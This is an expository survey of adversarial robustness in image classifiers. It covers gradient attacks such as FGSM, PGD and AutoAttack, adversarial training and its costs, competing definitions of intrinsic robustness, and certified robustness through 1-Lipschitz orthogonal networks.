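# Intrinsic and training-induced adversarial robustness in neural networks

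## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Such a network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still mislabel a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to classify such pictures correctly. A network may get some of this ability from its design or from training on attacked pictures. Distinguishing these two sources requires knowing what counts as an attack, how researchers measure resistance to it, and what training on attacked pictures involves.

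### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example for a picture x with correct class y is a valid picture x′, within a distance ε of x, for which the network's highest-scoring class is not y. Pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice of distance, the radius ε and the attacker's knowledge of the network make up the threat model, and a claim of robustness means little without one. For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, object to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can label that.

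Most papers limit the attacker's change using one of two distances. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Digital pictures usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), and the attacker chooses how to distribute the change across the values. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, is 0.5. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the attacker can change all of them by a little over 2 levels each or a single one by half the range.

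Neither ball models human sight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for very small ℓ∞ balls on the grounds that a camera storing 8 bits per value discards differences finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. The customary radius of 8/255 is well above that limit, but it has the advantage that everyone can reproduce it.

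A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's output, which is either the scores for all classes or, in a stricter version, only the predicted class. Some black-box attackers instead build a substitute network and attack that, hoping the adversarial examples will also fool the original.

### One step and many steps

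Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, w·x, to explain why a change of 3% per value matters. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs whose weights have average absolute value m. This increase grows with n even when ε is fixed, so in a picture with thousands of values, many negligible changes add up to a large change in the score. Neural networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave in nearly linear ways because these are easier to train.

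The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this idea to a whole network. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the number that training tries to make small, for a network with weights θ. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one full step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this one step with ε = 0.25 made a normally trained network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

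FGSM is exact for a linear model. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection back into the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ ball, it clips each input value to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 1. Attackers often start from a random point in the ball and may repeat the run from several starting points.

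The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues used the training method described below to make a CIFAR-10 network more robust. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

All three measurements used the same network, so its true robust accuracy was the same in each. True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that have no adversarial example anywhere in the ball, and none of the three attacks measures it directly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may simply have missed one. Researchers report the share of pictures on which the strongest attack they tried fails, so the reported robust accuracy is either equal to the true value or higher.

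A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certificates rather than attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a certificate as a proof that no change within the radius alters the prediction. Certificates are often too conservative to be useful, but the lower bound is occasionally close to the upper bound from attacks. Most networks have no bounds as tight as those for one MNIST network, which has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under a strong set of attacks. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

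That set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together because defenders kept testing their own work with badly tuned PGD. They traced the failures partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, cross-entropy. Multiply all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 and its decisions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nowhere to go. (This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.) AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

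- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and restarts from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD uses another loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that any rescaling cancels out. The attack aims in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
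- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen wrong class, where the two APGD attacks look for any error inside the ball.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all.

The last of these, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search. The ℓ∞ version first adds vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. At each iteration, it picks a square patch at a random position, sets the change in each colour channel of that patch to +ε or −ε, and queries the network. It keeps the new patch only if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score shrinks. The patches get smaller as the search proceeds. Because the attack uses only the network's scores, vanishing gradients don't hinder it.

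Using several different attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. Against one published defence with 79.28% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures), FAB did not lower accuracy at all. Square Attack lowered the same network's accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. For 48 of 49 published models, Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. The correction was modest for the Mądry defence on CIFAR-10, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

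Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it remains one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 defended networks with a larger pool of attacks. Under an ℓ2 threat model, one model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified 20.3% of images correctly against AutoAttack but only 15.5% against the paper's own ensemble. For ℓ∞ attacks the two were close, with AutoAttack slightly stronger on average. Some papers still use weaker tests. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, measures worst-case robustness with 20-step attacks alone, which gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than AutoAttack does, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

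### Training on attacked pictures

Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images. As Goodfellow and colleagues observed, this objective does not require stable predictions when those images change slightly, so a designer who wants stability has to build it into the training procedure. When they mixed FGSM examples into training, their MNIST network's error on new FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% error), because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, while those of an attacker's changes add up.

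Mądry and colleagues turned this into a general objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

In each training step with their CIFAR-10 settings, the algorithm draws a batch of labelled pictures and moves each to a random point in its ε-ball. It then takes seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current network, holding the weights fixed. Next, it computes the loss on the attacked pictures with their original labels and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update them. It then discards the attacked pictures, because the network has changed and the next batch needs fresh attacks.

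The weight update treats the worst δ as fixed, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the justification is empirical, based on the steady fall in adversarial loss seen in practice. The quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow family of FGSM examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

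### What it costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. *SORA* (2026) counts one such pair per batch for standard training, two for FGSM training and eleven for 10-step PGD training. More hardware does not remove the delay, because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes of its own PGD baseline. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted scaling laws in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* and found that additional compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

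Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The Mądry CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on them after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial drop in clean accuracy.

Zhao gives a toy example of how such a penalty can arise. Suppose one feature agrees with the label (+1 or −1) in, say, 95% of cases, and 1,000 weaker features each have a mean of 0.1 times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives about 99.9% accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of their means, making that classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, so a robust classifier has to rely on it and accuracy drops to 95%.

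It is less clear whether natural images also force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether the trade-off is inherent, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists additional unlabelled data among the ways to reduce it. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from having too few training images.

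### Architecture, training procedure and data

Robust accuracy is measured on a trained network, which depends on at least its architecture, its training procedure and its data. The architecture is the design fixed before training, including the layers, the connections between them, the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies), the width and the depth. The training procedure includes the loss, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, and any attack run during training. The data are the images and labels, including any generated by another model.

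Changing any one of these can change the result substantially. For one MNIST architecture trained by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 was 6.4% after standard training and 95.6% after adversarial training. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) compared 6,466 architectures that shared one standard training scheme. Among networks with the same number of parameters, mean robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) shows the role of data. With the same training budget but more samples, a network of 79 million parameters scored one point higher under AutoAttack than the previous record holder, which had 267 million.

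Architecture, training procedure and data interact in their effects on robustness. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD training to very small networks, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although standard training had made the same architectures accurate. The effect of PGD training therefore depends on the architecture, which makes it hard to tell how much of a network's robustness comes from its architecture, its training procedure or its data.

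## What counts as intrinsic robustness

Take an architecture a and a training procedure t, and let R(a, t) be the robust accuracy of the network that t produces from a. The data, the threat model and the attack stay fixed. Write t₀ for one particular standard training recipe and t₁ for one particular adversarial training recipe. Then:

- The intrinsic robustness of a is R(a, t₀).
- The trained robustness of a is R(a, t₁).
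- The training gain of a is R(a, t₁) − R(a, t₀).

The definition of intrinsic robustness includes a training procedure because an architecture without weights has no robust accuracy. Each setting of the weights gives a different function from images to scores, and robust accuracy is a property of one such function. Random weights are not a useful basis for comparison, because a random network classifies images at roughly chance accuracy, attacked or not. The highest robust accuracy that any weights could give the architecture is not useful either. Nobody can compute that maximum, and it would probably be much the same for every large architecture, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function. A claim of intrinsic robustness is therefore a claim about which weights training tends to find when robustness is not a training objective.

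Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, use the phrase in this sense. They bred architectures by simulated evolution, giving each candidate standard training, attacking it, and mutating the best. They then compared the winner with NSGA-Net, the older architecture from which the search had started, training each network ten times under each recipe. Their robust accuracies count only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Multiplying by clean accuracy turns them into shares of all test pictures, as in this table for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

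| Attack | Architecture | Intrinsic robustness | Trained robustness | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | NSGA-Net | 38.0% | 55.1% | 17.1 points |
| FGSM | NERO-Net | 44.8% | 50.5% | 5.7 points |
| 20-step PGD | NSGA-Net | 0.0% | 43.1% | 43.1 points |
| 20-step PGD | NERO-Net | 0.1% | 37.6% | 37.5 points |

The measured gain from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack. Under PGD, both architectures have almost no robustness before adversarial training, so the gain nearly equals the trained robustness. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM during the search because a stronger attack would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to about zero, leaving no differences for evolution to select on. They also warn that it would be misleading to call the winning architecture robust. A little more robustness is visible under an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where 20-step PGD leaves NERO-Net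 at 8.1% accuracy and NSGA-Net at 0.3%.

Even with the same architecture and no adversarial training, robustness can vary with the standard training recipe. During the search, where training stopped after 30 minutes at most, the winning architecture scored 33.25% under FGSM on the pictures it had classified correctly. After 350 epochs (passes over the data) of standard training, it scored 47.88% on a different set of held-out pictures.

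Figures from different papers can differ by far more. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 23.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after standard training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7% for the same architecture, dataset and radius. The earlier paper used 10 PGD steps and the later one 100, and their training recipes also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference. A figure for "the intrinsic robustness of ResNet-50" therefore means little unless t₀ and the attack are specified.

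### Three other meanings

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define intrinsic robustness with no architecture in it at all. For them it is the best robustness that any classifier in some family can reach on a given distribution of pictures. Let f* be the true labelling. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is the probability that a random picture x has some x′ within ε of it where f(x′) ≠ f*(x′). The intrinsic robustness of a family F is then

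1 − inf over f in F of AdvRisk(f)

They take F to be all classifiers that mislabel at least a share α of pictures. Without that condition the definition would be trivial, because f* itself has no adversarial risk.

The question then becomes geometric. Call the set of mislabelled pictures E. An attacker can succeed from any picture within ε of E, so the adversarial risk is the probability of landing in the enlarged set E_ε. The smallest value this can take is the concentration function of the data distribution μ:

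h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

In some high-dimensional distributions, any set of even modest size is close to nearly all other points, so no classifier that makes a few mistakes can be robust, whatever its architecture or training. Mahloujifar and colleagues investigated whether real image datasets have this property. They covered the dense clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the set of mistakes, and searched for the boxes that made this set grow least when it was expanded to include nearby points.

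On CIFAR-10, a search found an error set holding 14.22% of test images that grew only to 29.21% when expanded by 8/255. The Mądry network, with 12.70% ordinary error, had an adversarial risk of 52.96%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the expanded set held 8.28% of test images and the network's adversarial risk was 10.70%. Because the search covers only some of the possible error sets, the true minimum may be lower (sampling error aside), so the ceiling on CIFAR-10 robustness is roughly 71% or higher for that error rate. Concentration therefore does not explain most of the Mądry network's vulnerability on CIFAR-10. However, the search produces only an error set, and there may be no practical way to train a classifier that has it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) keeps the same definition of intrinsic robustness.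 Under this definition, intrinsic robustness is a limit on R(a, t) for every a and t that leave at least a given ordinary error, and it doesn't help a designer choose an architecture.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, are after a score that does not depend on which test pictures happen to be in the sample. Let r(x, y) be the distance a picture can move in any direction before the classifier gets it wrong, with r = 0 if it is wrong already. Averaging r over a test set is the obvious measure, but a test set full of easy pictures will give a higher average than one full of hard pictures. Their remedy is to divide each radius by a function of the picture's loss ℓ:

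score = average of r(x, y) / g(ℓ(x, y)), where g(ℓ) = −log(e^ℓ − 1)

The choice of g comes from logistic regression with two classes. Let m be the classifier's raw score in favour of the correct class, and β its weight vector. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), so g(ℓ) equals m. The distance to the boundary is m/‖β‖, so the ratio of distance to g(ℓ) is 1/‖β‖ for every correctly classified picture, easy or hard. For deep networks, Giraudon and colleagues claim only that r grows approximately in line with g(ℓ), and they support this with experiments.

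The score has a weakness that robust accuracy lacks. In the logistic case, doubling β and the offset halves the score but leaves every decision and every distance to the boundary unchanged. The score also describes a single trained classifier rather than its architecture, since retraining the same architecture on adversarial images can change it.

The remaining sense is the easiest to confuse with R(a, t₀), because it concerns architecture. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to study the "intrinsic influence of network architecture" on robustness in *When NAS Meets Robustness*. NAS is neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. They built one large "supernet" containing every candidate architecture as a sub-network and trained it with 7-step PGD, activating a random sub-network for each batch. They then sampled 1,000 sub-networks with their inherited weights, gave each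 three more epochs of adversarial training, and attacked them. Average robust accuracy was 50.3%, with many architectures far below it. More densely connected architectures did better. A linear classifier given only each architecture's list of connections separated the top 300 from the bottom 300 with 98.7% accuracy on the data it was fitted to.

That is good evidence that architecture matters after adversarial training. In the notation above, Guo and colleagues measured how R(a, t₁) varies with a. Devaguptapu and colleagues object that training the whole search space adversarially makes it harder to assess what the architecture alone contributes, and Valentim and colleagues make a similar complaint about such studies. The objection is right about R(a, t₀), since the experiment provides no evidence about it. The objection applies less to the comparison Guo and colleagues made, because all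 1,000 networks went through the same kind of training. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the differences among them to architecture, or to how well each architecture responds to adversarial training.

### Hard cases

t₀ means training on ordinary data with an ordinary loss and no step aimed at robustness. This definition is clear enough for most published networks, but some methods are hard to classify under it.

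#### Data distilled from a robust model

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they use "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, standard training on pictures without those patterns should produce robust networks. To remove the patterns, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture x, they took an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until its activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of x, and gave the result x's label. The new picture should then contain the patterns that the robust network uses, and others only by accident.

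Standard training on these images gave a network substantial robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the trained network had almost none. The results were the same when the trained network and the source network had different architectures.

Later work has challenged this result. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, optimised training images directly, using a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network. On MNIST, the optimised images raised accuracy under PGD from 0.07% to 42.94%. But the resulting models had vanishing input gradients, and attacks that did not rely on those gradients broke them. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same failure in networks trained on the Ilyas data once the perturbation was large enough.

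Crawford and colleagues repeated the Ilyas experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and a 100-step PGD attack that aims at a chosen wrong class:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, pictures distilled from an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Standard, pictures distilled from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
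| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

At 8/255, the distilled data gave 2.0%, the same as the control, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. At 3/255 it does seem to have an effect, but the 42.2% result may well be too high, because a single gradient attack is a weak test for a method that Tsilivis and colleagues had already found to mask gradients.

The two papers explain the failure differently. Masked gradients cannot fully explain it in the replication, where a gradient attack succeeded on 98% of pictures at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues argue that the non-robust features came back. Most successful perturbations at that radius also shifted the outputs of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that the attacks exploited real patterns in the data rather than quirks of one set of weights. When Crawford and colleagues distilled a second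 set of pictures from the supposedly robust network, the pictures looked like those distilled from an ordinary one. On this account, robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, and a network trained in the standard way learns the non-robust parts again.

Whatever robustness remains at a perturbation size of 3/255 is not intrinsic, because an adversarially trained network generated the training images. The final training run itself contained no adversarial examples.

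#### A penalty on sensitive directions

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* does away with attacks altogether. The method applies to networks built from affine layers (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose z_ℓ is the input to the ReLUs at layer ℓ. The ReLUs change it by σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ, where σ is the ReLU function. During training, the algorithm sends this change through all the later affine layers A, skipping their ReLUs, and gets a vector in the space of class scores:

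φ_ℓ = A_L ⋯ A_(ℓ+1) (σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)

These vectors estimate the directions in which the network's nonlinear part can push its output. For each layer, training adds a term equal to the loss on f(x) + γφ_ℓ, with the network's current prediction as the label and γ a random number between −1 and 1. This term is large when adding φ_ℓ to the scores would change the prediction. The algorithm never alters an image, searches for a worst case or takes a gradient with respect to the pixels.

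The corresponding directions in pixel space are related to attack success. In the standard-trained MNIST network, they span seven of the 784 dimensions. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of images when it could change each by up to 10% of its ℓ2 norm. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in those seven dimensions cut the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random dimensions cut it only to 25.42%.

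The penalty also improved robustness, though less than PGD training did at the larger budgets. With the same architecture and the same 10% budget, accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.47% after standard training, 88.47% with the penalty and 93.69% after 40-step PGD training. The penalty and PGD training were nearly equal at a 2% budget (98.97% and 99.02%), but PGD training did much better at 15% (76.03% against 60.33%). All of these results are on MNIST, and the penalised network was the best of 25 random starts by validation accuracy, so the small differences deserve little weight. The 17-point improvement at the 10% budget is large enough to matter, and it came from the training, since the architecture did not change. The paper's title calls the method adversarial training, which fits its purpose, but the method uses no adversarial examples.

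#### Training that was meant for something else

Sharpness-aware minimisation is harder to classify. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights, rather than the images, change slightly. People normally use it to improve ordinary accuracy, but Crawford and colleagues found that it also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255. At 8/255 it made almost no difference (0.7% and 0.6%).

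It's better to define standard training, t₀, as a specific written recipe and use the same recipe for every architecture in the comparison. The recipe can include sharpness-aware minimisation or leave it out. If a training step were classified by its purpose instead, the answer would depend on the engineer's motives, and two people running identical code could get different answers.

Data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training pictures, raises the same difficulty. Valentim and colleagues count random crops and horizontal flips as standard, but they left out cutout, which blanks a random patch of the picture, even though the original NSGA-Net recipe included it. Crawford and colleagues used crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes in one experiment, and called that standard too. None of these methods searches for the worst-case alteration, so none is adversarial training.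 Heavy augmentation could still change R(a, t₀), and by different amounts for different architectures, so a ranking of architectures under light augmentation may not hold under heavy augmentation.

#### Robust starting weights and cleaned inputs

Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on ordinary pictures with an ordinary loss is standard training if judged by that stage alone, but some of the network's earlier robustness may survive. So t has to cover the whole history of the weights, back to random initialisation. In Guo and colleagues' study, three epochs of fine-tuning improved the sub-networks considerably, but their starting weights came from an adversarially trained supernet. A description of only those three epochs would leave out most of what made the sub-networks robust.

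Purification is applied after training. A separate program, often a generative model, tries to remove the attacker's changes from an image before the classifier receives it. The classifier's architecture and weights stay the same, so any improvement is neither intrinsic robustness nor training gain. One can treat the purifier and classifier as a single system, but then the purifier's architecture, data and training are part of a and t. The attacker must also be allowed to attack the combined system, because testing perturbations made for the classifier alone would only show that the purifier can undo attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

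### "No adversarial examples" is a different claim from "robust by architecture"

The first of these claims, that training never used adversarial examples, is about t. The second, that another architecture given the same training would have been less robust, is about a. Either can be true without the other, though authors sometimes infer the second from the first. The sensitivity penalty on MNIST used no adversarial examples, but its benefit came from training. Guo and colleagues used adversarial examples at every stage and still found large differences between architectures.

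Devaguptapu and colleagues asked whether a network's topology can give robustness "without any form of adversarial training". On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept 24.27% accuracy under 10-step PGD, while DARTS, a network found by automated search, kept 7.09%. None of the networks they compared was trained on adversarial examples. But they used published weights where they could and otherwise trained each network until it matched the accuracy in its original paper, so the training recipe differed between architectures. The 17-point difference could come from the architectures, from how people usually train them, or from both.

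To support a claim about architecture, an experimenter has to change the architecture a and keep the training t fixed. Jung and colleagues did this with their 6,466 architectures, all trained with one standard recipe. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) does the reverse in one experiment, training the same ResNet-18 architecture with a standard loss, with PGD training, and with two variants of PGD training (TRADES and MART), so architecture cannot explain the differences. When two networks differ in both architecture and training, separating the two effects requires testing at least the other two combinations, in which each architecture is trained with the other network's method.

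Swapping the architecture is also the quickest way to check a new method said to need no adversarial training. If the robustness survives the swap, as Ilyas and colleagues reported for their distilled images, the architecture was not its source. If the robustness vanishes, the architecture contributed something, which might be robustness or an obstacle to the attack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, an oscillatory network with self-supervised pretraining had high robust accuracy, but a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining had only 0.31%.

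## Networks whose sensitivity is bounded by construction

One family of networks has layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, whatever weights training finds, so a small change to a picture can produce only a small change in the scores. This guarantee makes the family the strongest candidate for robustness by architecture. For most other architectures, researchers learn how robust a trained network is only by attacking it. The guarantee does not rely on implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. Equivariant networks are also constrained by design, but their constraint makes outputs shift or rotate along with the picture, and they may still react sharply to small pixel changes.

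### Bounding each layer

A function F from pictures to class scores is L-Lipschitz if, for any two pictures x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both lengths are Euclidean, so the bound applies to ℓ2 attacks. The smallest L for which the bound holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. Any network made of standard layers other than attention has one, but Béthune, Boissin and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard (*Pay attention to your loss*, 2021).

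An upper bound is easier to compute, because a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, the two together magnify it at most sixfold. The constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. For an ordinary trained network, the product is usually far above the true constant, so the guarantee it gives is too weak to use. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1.

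A layer with Lipschitz constant 1 may still shrink most inputs, and the output of a deep stack of such layers would hardly depend on the input. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they satisfy WᵀW = I, which implies ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. They also do not shrink gradients during backpropagation.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, sort the remedies by where the constraint enters:

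- **In the loss.** A penalty on the size of WᵀW − I pulls the weights towards orthogonality. In practice they only come close, so the bound is not strict.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts a free matrix, and a formula turns it into an orthogonal one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is free. This W reverses every direction that V spans and leaves the perpendicular ones alone, so lengths stay the same.
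- **In the optimiser.** Each update multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do this with a fast approximation, and once per epoch they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

Convolutions are harder to constrain. Lai and colleagues work in the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and make each of those matrices orthogonal. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with layers that shift some channels by one position and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices.

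The ReLU activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it shortens a vector whenever it replaces a negative entry with zero. The usual substitute, MaxMin, groups units into pairs and outputs the larger value in each pair first, so (−3, 2) becomes (2, −3). This preserves the vector's length because it only reorders the entries.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights it computes from that same input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

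### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose the network F has Lipschitz constant 1 and, on an image x, the score of its top class a exceeds every other class's score by at least m. An attacker adds δ to the image, which changes the scores by d = F(x + δ) − F(x). The Lipschitz bound gives ‖d‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The lead of a over a rival b changes by d_a − d_b. For a given length of d, the attacker does most damage by lowering a's score and raising b's by the same amount, ‖d‖/√2 each. The lead then falls by √2 · ‖d‖, so

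new lead ≥ m − √2 · ‖δ‖

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm and its highest logit exceeds the second highest by m, no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < m/√2 can change the prediction. This bound, m/√2, is called the certified radius, and computing it takes one forward pass. For a Lipschitz constant of L, the radius is m/(L√2).

The customary test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of about 0.2. Two cases show how the test works:

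- With m = 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424. This exceeds 0.141, so the prediction passes.
- With m = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071, so the prediction fails. An adversarial example within 0.141 may or may not exist. The bound is simply too weak to exclude one.

A perturbation of this radius, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each channel value by only about 0.65 levels out of 255. The corners of the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 are about 12 times as far from the original image, so accuracies under the two threat models are not comparable.

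A wrong prediction can be stable too, so certified accuracy counts only test pictures that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. On CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues compared this lower bound on true robust accuracy with the upper bound from AutoAttack, using a version of their network, BRONet, with 81.1% clean accuracy:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
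|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

At the largest radius, the true value could lie anywhere in a 22-point range.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, constructed networks whose certificates fail for this reason, and showed that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test pictures. The certified radius can also be too large because a common method for finding a matrix's largest stretch factor approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Béthune and colleagues also checked one published type of "orthogonal" convolution and measured Lipschitz constants above 1.

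### What the bound leaves to training

If a network has Lipschitz constant K, dividing all its scores by K gives a network with constant 1. The scores stay in the same order, so the new network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. As Béthune and colleagues point out, a constant of 1 therefore cannot make a classifier robust on its own. The certified radius also stays the same, because it depends on the size of the margin relative to the constant, and the division reduces both by a factor of K.

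Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a change to the picture of length 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

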